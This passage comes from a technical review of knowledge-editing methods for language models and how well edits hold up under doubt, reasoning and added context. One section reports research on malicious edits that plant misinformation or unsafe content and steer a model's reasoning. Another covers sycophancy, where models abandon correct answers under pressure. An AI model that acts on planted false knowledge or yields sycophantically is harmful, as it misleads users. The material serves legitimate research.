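An edited model often still has the new fact even when doubt in the prompt stops it from giving the new answer. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues had the ROME-edited model first write down which fact the question was asking for, then answer. This raised the share of new answers under doubt from 16.9% to 75.5%. The instructions included a worked example with the first doubt prompt, which showed how to reduce the user's objection to a plain sentence such as "Tim Cook works for". The original objection was still in the input, so the model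 hadn't lost the new fact and could use it once it had restated the question. Computing the edit from more varied text didn't help, and the model kept only 13.5% of the new answers.

### Doubt about facts that nobody edited

Unedited models also change their answers when a user questions them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), asking "Are you sure?" led assistants to change between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of their first answers. Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by up to 27% on average across six datasets. These models are old, but they are from the same period as the Llama 2 models that Ma and colleagues edited, and "Are you sure?" is a much milder challenge than theirs.

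Tran's experiments on unedited models separate the user's objection from any answer the user supplies, which comes closer to the control that the editing studies lack. The user either asked again, agreed, said "I think that's wrong", or stated an answer, with or without an objection. A stated answer, right or wrong, often changed the model's answer. An objection alone made correct answers unstable but hardly ever corrected wrong ones.

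Tran followed up on 81 questions that Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) had answered wrongly twice. Asking again through the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied, they usually copied it word for word.

This suggests that editing research could make better use of bare doubt by testing whether a model retains the original fact after an edit. After a false edit, changing "Amazon" back to "Apple" corrects a wrong answer, which an unedited model rarely does in response to an objection alone. If edited models often made this correction, and named Apple much more often than other plausible employers, the original fact would have to come from memory, because the prompt doesn't supply it. Ma and colleagues' second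 prompt can't provide this evidence because it names the original answer.

The comparison is imperfect because some of Tran's models may never have learned the right answers, while a good editing test would use only facts that the model had learned before the edit.

### Ten challenges in a row

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested how edited facts hold up when the challenge continues. For their benchmark, HalluEditBench, they collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled about 2,000 for each of three models, and edited in the right answers.

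One edit corrected Llama 3's answer to the question of who founded the car maker Fiat. After the model answered this open question, the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, asked "Was Fiat founded by Giovanni Agnelli?", and told it to answer "Yes" or "No". They did this for up to ten turns and scored robustness at each turn as the share of "Yes" answers.

The results depended heavily on the base model. On Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), scores fell sharply over successive turns with every editor. On Llama 3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), ROME and MEMIT had relatively high scores that stayed almost the same throughout. The two methods that did best on the original question, GRACE and placing the new fact in the prompt, resisted challenges poorly. LoRA did too, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee a robust edit.

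GRACE's weakness probably has little to do with doubt, because a challenge followed by a yes-or-no question can easily fail to match the stored key that triggers the edit.

The correct reply is always "Yes", so the test can't distinguish a model that keeps its answer when challenged from one that tends to answer "Yes" regardless. Differences in this tendency could explain part of the gap between base models. HalluEditBench already contains questions whose correct answer is "No", such as whether Fiat's founder was the person the model had wrongly named, but Huang and colleagues don't use them in the robustness test. Adding them would identify models that answer "Yes" to everything.

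Between the original question and the first challenge, the model also goes from producing a name to confirming one at the same time as it comes under pressure, so only the changes between later turns isolate the effect of repetition. Those changes are encouraging for Llama 3 and Mistral, because ROME and MEMIT edits that survived the early challenges mostly survived the later ones. They are also a reason for caution in applying the Llama 2 results of Ma and colleagues to newer models.

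### Users who argue

A persistent user is likely to add reasons. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, has templates for many styles of argument, such as saying that teachers always taught the user the answer, that most sources agree with it, or that recent research supports it. In the Tim Cook example, each of these would name Apple, so much of their effect could come from the answer itself rather than the reason given for it.

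None of these templates provides evidence that the model can examine. "The latest research indicates" mentions research without citing any, much like the passages with unsupported authority in Anand's study. Such references still seem to persuade models. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of several model families on factual and medical questions found that rebuttals with citations triggered sycophancy most effectively. Giving more weight to a cited claim is reasonable if the citation is real, but a model without access to the source can't check that.

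There is little evidence on how persuasion affects edited knowledge. The 2026 study found that each challenge weakened the edit further, but it tested edited opinions rather than facts with a single right answer. The doubt prompts and HalluEditBench include no reasons for the model to change its answer. So we don't know whether an edited model would give up "Amazon" more readily for a company filing with a date on it than for "everyone I know says Apple".

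An experiment could test this by varying both the answer the user proposes and the support the user gives for it. The user would name either the original answer or a third company, and would offer no support, an empty appeal to authority, or a specific document that the model can read. If the model switched to the original answer more often than to the third company, that would point to memory of the original. If it switched as often for empty appeals as for documents, the problem would be its judgement rather than a weak edit. Repeating the arguments with facts the model already knew would show whether the edit had made it easier to persuade.

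## Chain-of-thought reasoning and the return of the original fact

When a model works through a question in writing, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, each sentence it writes becomes context for the next. If its first steps concern Apple's products, the model has produced its own distracting passage, even if the prompt never mentioned Apple.

Suppose a model has been edited to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon, and a user asks it which city his employer is headquartered in. The right answer after the edit is Seattle. The table shows one possible chain of thought. The invented figures show how likely "Amazon" would be, relative to "Apple", if the model had to complete "Tim Cook works for" at each step.

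| Line the model has just written | "Amazon" relative to "Apple" |
|---|---|
| None, only the question | 20 times as likely |
| "Tim Cook introduced the iPhone 12 in 2020." | 5 times as likely |
| "The iPhone 12 runs iOS." | 1.25 times as likely |
| "Apple develops iOS." | 0.3 times as likely |

The next line is "So he works for Apple", and the answer is Cupertino. All three lines in the table are true, and the edit was meant to leave them unchanged. An edit scores higher on specificity tests when it preserves neighbouring facts like these, but the better it preserves them, the more ways the model still has to infer Apple. Once the model has written "Apple", attention at later tokens can also copy the name from the text.

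The edited fact never appears in this chain. In other chains, the model might state the fact and then correct it: "Tim Cook works for Amazon. Wait, he is Apple's chief executive." Or it might state the edited fact but draw a conclusion based on the original fact: "Tim Cook works for Amazon, so his employer's headquarters are in Cupertino." Making the edit easier to recall would help only when the edited fact is missing from the chain.

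The original answer seems to be less of a problem when the model has to answer without reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues found that ROME edits to GPT-J lowered the original answer's average probability on multi-step questions from 12.61% to 3.65%. The edited model was more likely to give the new answer where it didn't belong than to return to the original one.

### Fact recall and coherence

Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, split the chance that an edited model reaches the right new conclusion into two factors:

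P(conclusion | question) = P(edited facts | question) × P(conclusion | question, edited facts)

The first factor is low if the model doesn't recall the edited facts. The second is low if the model recalls them but then corrects or ignores them. The equation leaves out lucky guesses, where the model reaches the conclusion without the facts.

Their dataset, ReCoE, has 5,037 questions that require comparing, sorting, finding an extreme, counting, adding or subtracting. One asks whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The Blackhawks lead six to five, and the edits swap the two teams' records. Hua and colleagues edited Tülu models, which are Llama models trained to follow instructions. They put the new facts in the prompt, used QLoRA (a memory-saving form of LoRA), or used MEMIT. The table shows how often the model's answer changed from the original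 to the new one.

| Model size | Editor | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | New facts in the prompt | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| 7 billion | QLoRA | 8.2% | 14.0% |
| 7 billion | MEMIT | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| 13 billion | New facts in the prompt | 27.8% | 44.7% |
| 13 billion | QLoRA | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| 13 billion | MEMIT | 9.8% | 5.5% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning improved results on average when the new facts were in the prompt or had been trained in with QLoRA, but it made MEMIT's results worse. MEMIT's drop is poor evidence that the original facts came back, because its edits had damaged the models. In the smaller model, the share of chains whose facts supported their answer fell from 87.4% to 15.1%. ReCoE's facts often have complex subjects, such as events, which MEMIT is poorly suited to editing.

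The QLoRA results are better evidence that edited facts fail to appear in chain-of-thought reasoning. QLoRA made most of the new statements more probable than the originals, and 81.4% of the smaller model's chains remained coherent, but the facts in those chains seldom agreed with the edits. Some were presumably the original facts and others new errors, so the study doesn't show how often the model reverted to the originals.

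The two columns also cover different questions. The percentages are consistent with counting only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly with the same kind of prompt, and writing out steps roughly doubled the number of such questions for the smaller model. On comparisons, MEMIT apparently changed 44 of 128 answers without steps and 24 of 676 with them. Some of the 44 may be guesses, since a damaged model that picks between two teams at random gives the new answer half the time.

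### Steps that ask for the edited fact

Step-by-step prompting can help because one of the steps may closely resemble the edit prompt. The question "Which company employs Steve Jobs's successor?" doesn't contain Tim Cook's name, so a model that answers at once has to work out the name internally. According to *CaKE* (2025), editing at fixed layers fails in such cases if the subject emerges only after the edited layers. The edit then has no effect, and the model uses the old fact. Consistent with this, ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second in a chain than when it was the first.

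A model avoids this problem if it writes "Steve Jobs's successor is Tim Cook", because the name is then in the text and passes through the edited layer like any other mention of Cook. Two earlier results fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues' ROME-edited model withstood doubt much better after restating the question, and most of the correct answers in Ye and colleagues' chat test began with the new fact.

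Whether written steps help or harm an edit therefore probably depends on what the model writes first. Starting with "Tim Cook works for" makes Amazon more likely as the answer, while starting with the iPhone makes Apple more likely. Researchers could test this by supplying the first line themselves.

Other methods try to make the edited fact available when the model reasons without writing out its steps. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes redundant editing, which runs ROME separately at layers from the 5th to the 20th and then loads all the edited layers into one model. A copy of the new fact should then be available wherever the subject emerges in that range. This may increase overfitting, because ROME computes each copy to produce the new answer by itself.

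*ACE* (2025) edits both the layers that lead to the intermediate subject and those that supply the answer. It tested whether the edit works through the intermediate step by masking the final part of the edit. In the paper's example, activation for the intermediate subject, "basketball", remained strong, while activation for the final answer fell by more than 40%. Neither method would stop a model from writing about the iPhone first.

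### Changed plans and rejected edits

Moving Tim Cook to Amazon changes the answer to the headquarters question but not the plan for answering it, which is still to find the employer and then its headquarters. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, tested whether models keep to the same plan after an edit. They asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) 300 questions from MQuAKE and extracted the list of relations in each chain before and after editing. They then calculated

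similarity = Σ sim(rᵢ, r′ᵢ) / max(n, m)

where rᵢ and r′ᵢ are the relations at step i before and after the edit, and n and m are the lengths of the two lists. Identical plans score 1. None of the four methods they tested exceeded 0.65. MEMIT scored lowest, but the three methods that supply edits as text also changed the plan. In some of these cases, the model stopped pursuing the question and tried to resolve the conflict between the new fact and its memory.

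The measure compares the lists position by position, so it exaggerates the effect of small additions. If the plan "employer, headquarters" becomes "product introduced, employer, headquarters", no position matches and the similarity is low, even though the original plan is intact. Wang and colleagues also found that methods with more similar plans answered more accurately, but handling edits badly could lower both similarity and accuracy.

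Outright rejection of an edit is easiest to see in models trained to reason before they answer. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Vision-R1, which reasons about images. In one case, the model was given a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, with an edit stating that the institution was Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the library in its reasoning, noted the conflict and rejected the edit. Such an edit can still score close to 100% under teacher forcing, because the model does not write out its reasoning in that test.

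Huang and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning based it on the edited fact. These are the results for edits placed in the prompt, tested with a different photograph of the same thing:

| Model | Image compatible with the edit | Image contradicts the edit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no written reasoning | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no built-in written reasoning | 23.7% | 6.1% |
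| Vision-R1, trained to reason | 57.2% | 10.8% |

They attribute the drop to the ability to reason against the edit. However, Qwen2.5-VL, which had no special training in written reasoning, did worse than Vision-R1, so such training can't be the whole explanation. Rejecting an edit also isn't always a fault. In the example, the edit is false and the photograph is evidence against it. An edit to Tim Cook's employer, by contrast, would usually conflict only with the model's memory.

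After Vision-R1's weights were changed by fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of its outputs kept the format that separates reasoning from the answer.

Among text-only models, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their edits were plausible updates, such as a new chief executive, with invented people the model couldn't know. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit succeeded on 90% to 97% of the original questions but only 3.0% to 4.3% of multi-step questions when the model gave just the answer. Gao and colleagues report that these methods did especially poorly when the model reasoned step by step. Using a larger, more recent model evidently doesn't make such edits usable in reasoning.

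### Malicious edits that do steer reasoning

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat editing as an attack that inserts misinformation, bias or unsafe content, and report that it can reliably lead models to wrong or unsafe reasoning. Their results on false facts from MQuAKE show that the effect depends heavily on the editing method.

| Model and method | Edited fact recalled | Multi-step questions, before → after |
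|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), ROME | 100% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), MEMIT | 92.0% | 15.0% → 16.1% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), IKE | 55.9% | 13.8% → 30.1% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), WISE | 100% | 13.3% → 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, IKE | 91.4% | – → 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, PokeMQA | 95.3% | – → 70.1% |

ROME and MEMIT barely affected the multi-step answers, as in the studies that found failure. PokeMQA steered the answers most. It splits a question into simpler ones and looks up the edits relevant to each. The system then supplies the new fact at the step where it is needed, so the model doesn't have to recall it.

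The number of edits also affects accuracy. PokeMQA's score on DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.1% to 46.0% when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 questions. Wang and colleagues also pooled all the edits, and in their experiments PokeMQA scored only 16.8% with the much smaller Llama 3.1. Both studies counted a question as correct if the model answered any one of its rewordings correctly, so these scores overstate how reliably the model answers any single wording.

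ROME's low score does not necessarily mean that the original facts came back. When Mao and colleagues asked about each step separately, the ROME-edited model got 59.4% right. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, the model would answer about 24% of the dataset's two- to four-step questions correctly, close to the 21.0% observed. Many failures could therefore come from steps that the model also gets wrong on their own. The estimate is rough because the unedited model already scored 15.6%.

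ROME did better on MQuAKE's real updates, scoring 45.6% on the same model. Mao and colleagues suggest that editing works better when the change is plausible, but this set also has a larger share of two-step questions. A malicious edit can also do harm even if the model doesn't reach the conclusion the edit implies, since any wrong answer may satisfy an attacker.

### Editing the chain itself

If a model's reasoning steps bring back the original fact, an editing method can change those steps. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes one such method, EditCoT. An unedited model writes a chain of thought, EditCoT checks it for conflicts with the new fact, and a second, trained model revises it repeatedly. In the Tim Cook example, EditCoT would have to replace both "Apple" and "Cupertino" in the chain.

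DecKER, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the names out of the plan from the start. The model first writes something like "Tim Cook works for (a company). That company has its headquarters in (a city)". DecKER then fills each blank from the stored edits if one applies, and otherwise from the model's memory. Since the plan contains no iPhone and no Apple, it can't lead the model back to them. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on MQuAKE:

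| Method | False facts | Real updates |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 6.8% | 44.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| EditCoT | 36.0% | 74.6% |
| DecKER, one plan | 57.8% | 80.9% |
| DecKER, best of six plans | 59.0% | 81.3% |

The advantage isn't universal. On real updates with Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), EditCoT scored 74.5% and DecKER at most 70.8%.

Reason-KE, by Wu and colleagues, has the model acknowledge the new facts, select the relevant ones, apply them and draw the conclusion. It scored 90.2% on MQuAKE's false facts with Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), and adding four irrelevant facts lowered this score by at most 6.3%. DecKER's task was harder in one respect, because it had to search 2,764 stored edits.

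Training on such chains requires examples in which the steps support the answer. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) obtains them by instructing a model to break a question into steps and follow the edited facts strictly. *EtCon* (2025) asks a model to reason naturally towards the new answer without mentioning an update, then overwrites the final answer with the verified new fact. It discards chains that clearly contradict that fact, but any it misses would teach the model to give an answer its reasoning doesn't support. *Reason-KE++* (2025) raises the related objection that intermediate steps are hard to supervise in earlier methods, so a model can learn shortcuts.

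The CRANE method trains a model to rely on an edited fact when an image contradicts it, by rewarding reasoning that cites the fact and uses a word such as "however" or "despite". The trained model based its answer on the edit in 96.9% of conflict cases. On multi-step questions with a conflict, it also used the edited fact as a step 96.9% of the time, but only 40.8% of its final answers were correct. It reverted to what the image showed in 1.7% of cases, so most of the remaining errors had some other cause, perhaps gaps in the model's knowledge of the new answer.

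Gao and colleagues trained the new facts into the weights using questions that depend on them. A teacher model reads a background story about the update and answers multi-step questions, and a student model learns to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story. On the plausible updates, the student answered 93.8% of multi-step questions correctly without writing out steps, compared with 86.5% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions about the new facts. The gap was much wider on questions that combined two or three new facts, where the student scored 71.9% and the fine-tuned model 36.5%.

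## Methods for computing edits that hold across contexts

A locate-then-edit method computes a weight change in four steps. It selects texts to surround the subject's name, computes a key from them, searches for a value that produces "Amazon", and solves for a weight change that maps the key to the value. Each step affects how well the edit holds up when the wording or the preceding text changes, and researchers have tried to improve all four.

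### Distracting prefixes in the search for the value

MEMIT puts short snippets in front of the edit prompt when it searches for its value, and most of these are unrelated to the fact. In Context Robust Editing (CoRE), Park and colleagues, who built CHED, replace the snippets with combinations of the subject, the original answer and the new answer. For the edit to Tim Cook's employer, one prefix might be "Tim Cook Apple". The model's value vectors vary much more across these prefixes than across MEMIT's snippets, so the search has to find a value that works in more varied contexts.

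CoRE also adds a penalty to the search. MEMIT looks for the value v that minimises

L_orig(v) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P(o* | xⱼ + p) + D_KL(v)

where p is the edit prompt, x₁ to x_N are the prefixes, and D_KL is the term that protects the model's other information about the subject. CoRE minimises L_orig + L_prefix, where

L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖hᵢ(ℓ) − hⱼ(ℓ)‖²

Here hᵢ(ℓ) is the model's hidden state at layer ℓ when prefix i comes first, L is the number of layers in the sum, D is the length of a hidden state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum over pairs equals N times the sum of squared distances from the average hidden state, so the penalty reduces the variance across prefixes. The penalty should add little computation because the search already runs the model on every prefix.

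These are the results after 1,000 edits, under the rule that the first 50 tokens must contain the new answer and not the original:

| Text before the edit prompt | Llama 3: MEMIT | Llama 3: new prefixes only | Llama 3: full CoRE | Mistral: MEMIT | Mistral: new prefixes only | Mistral: full CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Hop word of the subject | 82.2% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 80.3% | 83.8% |
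| Hop word of the original answer | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| Sentence naming the original answer | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 63.0% |

CoRE raises scores most where added context had lowered them most, and it barely changes scores without context. Both the new prefixes and the penalty contribute to the gain. When the context contains hop words of the original answer, the prefixes account for most of the gain on Llama 3, and the penalty accounts for most of it on Mistral.

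CoRE still fails on almost half of the edits to Llama 3 when the prompt follows a sentence that names the original answer, even though its search uses prefixes that contain that name. The search only rewards the model for producing "Amazon" right after the edit prompt, and no term in the loss discourages later mentions of Apple. In the test, an output also fails if it mentions Apple up to 50 tokens later.

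CoRE also improves on MEMIT when the distracting sentence is in a user's chat message. With hop words of the original answer and a 10-token limit, CoRE's success rate was 84.9%, compared with 73.9% for MEMIT. CoRE scored 92.2% after random sentences in the same position, so related text still did more harm than unrelated text, but the gap was 7.3 points, compared with 13.5 for MEMIT.

Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to changes in attention. After a CoRE edit, the model attends less to hop words of the original answer and more to those of the new one. But attention shifted in the same directions after MEMIT edits in plain text, so the direction alone can't explain why CoRE does better.

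On the paper's measures, CoRE's robustness didn't come with more damage elsewhere than MEMIT caused. On Llama 3, CoRE's specificity was 34.8%, compared with 34.7% for MEMIT, and its average on five tests of general ability was 47.6, compared with 47.1. But this specificity score covers other subjects, such as Craig Federighi. A search that makes "Amazon" likely after every prefix might also make it more likely when someone asks for Cook's birth date, and the main experiments don't test questions like that.

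### An adapter that corrects the key

CoRE still relies on the keys that the model itself produces. A different name for the subject can produce a very different key, and the prompt then receives only a small share of the edit. Yan and colleagues address this with a small network, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), which adjusts the key before it reaches the edited matrix:

k̂ = f_gate(k) · f_proj(k) + k

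For each token, f_proj computes a correction to the key, which is applied only if the output of f_gate is at least 0.9.

To train the adapter, they collect keys for alternative names of the subject in different contexts, then pull those keys towards k*, the key used for the edit. The loss is

L = −|(k̂_s / ‖k̂_s‖)ᵀC⁻¹k*| + α · MSE(k̂*, k*)

where k̂_s is the adjusted key of an alternative name and k̂* is the adjusted version of k* itself. The first term rewards similarity. Dividing by the length of k̂_s is necessary because the adapter would otherwise learn to make keys longer instead of turning them in the right direction. The second term, a mean squared error, keeps the adapter from moving k*.

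The paper calls this training contrastive, which usually means pulling matching items together and pushing others apart, but neither term pushes away the keys of other subjects. Protecting facts about Kobe Bryant from an edit to Michael Jordan therefore depends on the gate staying closed.

The researchers tested the adapter on inputs that it had seen in training and on new inputs of the same kinds. These are the results for single edits to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), averaged over three runs:

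| Input | ROME | ROME + adapter | MEMIT | MEMIT + adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject, seen | 61.0% | 88.0% | 73.3% | 89.9% |
| Another name for the subject, new | 62.6% | 75.5% | 73.4% | 84.4% |
| Shuffled name, seen | 13.0% | 59.9% | 30.0% | 58.9% |
| Shuffled name, new | 13.7% | 28.7% | 32.0% | 45.2% |
| Unrelated long text, seen | 89.8% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Unrelated long text, new | 89.8% | 91.3% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
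| Benchmark paraphrase | 63.8% | 66.9% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Related facts left unchanged | 96.1% | 94.6% | 91.2% | 90.8% |

For ROME, the gain on alternative names falls from 27.0 points for seen names to 12.9 for new ones, which is still a useful improvement. Someone editing a fact could list the subject's common names in advance, so the figures for seen names are relevant to names on that list, and the figures for new names to any it misses.

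CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name but change the words around it, so some failures on them arise in later attention layers, where a corrected key can't help. The small gain on paraphrases suggests that key drift causes only a minority of ROME's failures on paraphrases, but doesn't prove it, because the adapter may not correct the keys in those prompts.

The adapter has to stay in the model and be trained in addition to the edit. Yan and colleagues tested only one fact at a time, so it isn't clear how well the gates would work with a thousand edits in place.

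### RoSE: equal weight for every direction

To avoid the covariance trap, in which the weight update magnifies small shifts in the key, Liu and colleagues propose an editor named RoSE that replaces the covariance matrix C with the identity matrix I:

W′ = W + (V − WK)Kᵀ(I + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys and V holds the new values. The identity matrix treats all directions alike. It also makes the inverse possible, because several facts about one subject have nearly identical keys, so KKᵀ alone would have no inverse.

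RoSE computes the value differently as well. For each relation r, such as "works for", it averages the gradients from a set P_r of prompts with different linguistic forms:

g_r = (1/|P_r|) Σ_{p∈P_r} ∇L(p, o_r)

where o_r is the new answer for that relation. It then combines these averages across the relations and uses the result to optimise one value for the subject. The aim is a value that still works when the key shifts a little. Removing either this step or the identity matrix lowered scores on edited facts and paraphrases, though both reduced versions still did better than MEMIT-Merge.

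The table shows two tests. For S2RKE, the researchers made several edits to each subject and queried the edited models with 2,000 instruction-style prompts. For LoCoMo-Edit, which they built from a dataset of long conversations, they edited in many facts about one character and then asked the model questions about them. The F1 score for this test measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer.

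| Model and method | S2RKE: edited facts | S2RKE: paraphrases | LoCoMo-Edit: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), unedited | 26.0 | 38.7 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 13.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 8.8 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), unedited | 22.4 | 41.2 | 9.4 |
| MEMIT | 35.9 | 44.4 | 10.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 34.3 | 44.1 | 9.5 |
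| MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 14.4 |
| RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 24.5 |

The unedited models already score around 40 on S2RKE's paraphrases, so RoSE's 63.8 and 66.9 are gains of about 25 points. On LoCoMo-Edit, the gains are 10.6 and 15.1 points, and questions about time remain the hardest, with scores of 19.1 and 14.7. These results are the best in the comparison but far too low for a usable memory of a conversation. The comparison doesn't include a model with the conversation in its prompt, whose score would show how much of the shortfall comes from strict scoring.

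Overfitting increased when Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases to MEMIT's search, so averaging over several wordings might be expected to have the same effect. RoSE may partly avoid the problem because it optimises several relations together, and a value that produced "Amazon" for every question about Cook would fail on his other edited facts. This wouldn't protect facts the edit leaves out.

RoSE also requires all edits to one subject to be made together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable for facts that arrive one by one. An agent that learned about Cook's new employer on Monday and his new home on Tuesday would have to redo Monday's edit along with Tuesday's. This is a serious limitation for a method that Liu and colleagues present as a foundation for agents' memory.

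### SUIT: fewer directions for the key and the value

RoSE restores the weight of directions in which keys are large, whereas SUIT, by Park, Kim and Jo, removes the strongest of these directions from the key. The reasoning is that many subjects share these directions, so an edit that uses them also affects other subjects.

To find the shared directions, the researchers collect the keys of 10,000 entities and apply a singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how much of the keys' total squared length they account for. They take the strongest directions until these cover a set proportion of the total (40% for Llama 3), put them in a matrix U, and subtract that part of the key:

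k′ = k − UUᵀk

The earlier two-dimensional example, in which ordinary keys were largest in the first coordinate and k* was (2, 1), shows the likely effect. Removing the first coordinate leaves k′ = (0, 1). The other Apple executive's share of the edit falls from 0.75 to 0, but the share for the reworded prompt about Cook also falls, from 0.70 to 0.40.

On Llama 3, adding only SUIT's change to the key to AlphaEdit raised specificity from 31.0% to 74.7% but lowered the paraphrase score from 88.7% to 77.9%. The change protects other subjects but makes edits hold less well under rewording, so SUIT needs its second component to recover the loss.

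That component limits how the edit can change the subject's vector h. SUIT searches for two directions of length 1, w₁ for the new answer and w₂ for the original, and adds

δ′ = (hᵀw₂ − hᵀw₁)w₁ + (hᵀw₁ − hᵀw₂)w₂

If h has a component of 1 along w₁ and 5 along w₂, the edit changes these to 5 and 1, provided the two directions are perpendicular. The search maximises the probability of the new answer, with a penalty of λ(w₁ᵀw₂)² to keep the directions close to perpendicular.

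Swapping two perpendicular components leaves a vector's length unchanged. This is useful because Ye and colleagues found that ordinary locate-then-edit searches can produce vectors far longer than normal, and that avoiding this reduced overfitting. SUIT also explicitly acts on the original answer, whereas ROME and MEMIT are designed only to make the new answer more probable. But the roles of w₁ and w₂ aren't fully separate. In an edit that changes Chrome's developer from Google to Apple, each direction both raised "Apple" and lowered "Google".

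With both components, SUIT scored 99.7% on the edit prompts, 90.3% on paraphrases and 74.2% on specificity after 1,000 edits. On CHED, it scored 91.2% after a hop word of the original answer and 92.0% after a sentence naming that answer, compared with 87.9% and 88.6% for AlphaEdit. A hop word lowers SUIT's score by 8.5 points and AlphaEdit's by 9.4, so the two are about equally sensitive to context.

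SUIT's robustness is harder to attribute to overfitting than AlphaEdit's, because SUIT left about three quarters of the answers about neighbouring subjects intact, while AlphaEdit changed most of them. This advantage shrinks as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits, SUIT's specificity had fallen to 19.5%, compared with 12.8% for AlphaEdit, and its paraphrase score of 58.2% was below AlphaEdit's 69.4%.

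### Imitating a model that has the fact in its prompt

All these methods still maximize the probability of the new answer after the edit prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, Learn the Inference, instead trains the edited model to behave like an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. They chose this target because an unedited model given "Tim Cook works for Amazon" can usually answer "Amazon" and still treat Cook as the same person.

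Let P be the unedited model's output distribution, P′ the edited model's, p the edit prompt, and f the new fact written as a sentence. The method adds three constraints to the search for the value:

L_subject = KL(v′ | p ‖ v | f + p)

L_output = KL(P′(· | p) ‖ P(· | f + p))

L_new = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P′(o* | xⱼ + p)

L_subject compares the two models' vectors, v′ and v, at the last subject token in a layer above the edited one. L_output compares their predictions for the next word. L_new is the usual objective for making the new answer likely. The search minimises a weighted sum of all three.

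Suppose the unedited model gives "Amazon" a probability of 85% when the fact is in its prompt. Raising the edited model's probability from 85% to 99% would still lower L_new, but it would increase L_output. The edit is therefore less likely to push the answer to near certainty, and such near certainty is one of the likely causes of overfitting.

These are the results for GPT-J on the EVOKE benchmark, where LTI stands for Learn the Inference:

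| Measure | Unedited | ROME | ROME + LTI | MEMIT | MEMIT + LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases: new answer beats original | 15.5% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| Other questions about the subject: correct answer beats new | 80.4% | 6.8% | 28.4% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| New fact stated before a question about another subject: correct beats new | 64.8% | 32.6% | 49.7% | 39.3% | 48.6% |
| Multi-step questions: correct beats new | 94.2% | 34.9% | 69.8% | 50.5% | 61.4% |
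| Multi-step questions: probability of the correct answer | 5.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| Multi-step questions: probability of the original answer | 12.6% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

Learn the Inference greatly reduces overfitting but lowers paraphrase scores by 3 or 4 points. Zhang and colleagues consider this drop acceptable, which seems reasonable because an overfitted model can easily pass paraphrase tests. But the ROME-edited model still prefers the new answer to the correct one on about 72% of other questions about the subject.

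With ROME, the method doubles how often the correct answer to a multi-step question is more probable than the new answer. It does this entirely by making the new answer less probable, as the correct answer is no more probable than before. The original answer becomes more probable with both editors, so the method may reduce overfitting partly by weakening the edit.

Most of the benefit depends on L_output. Without it, ROME with Learn the Inference performed about as well as ordinary ROME. Removing L_subject lost only part of the improvement. The complete method also overfitted less than a version of ROME that used extra facts about the subject in its search, and it doesn't require anyone to write those facts.

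### Preference training, paraphrases and changes at run time

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the standard version, direct preference optimisation, the loss for a single pair is

L = −log σ(β[Δ(Amazon) − Δ(Apple)])

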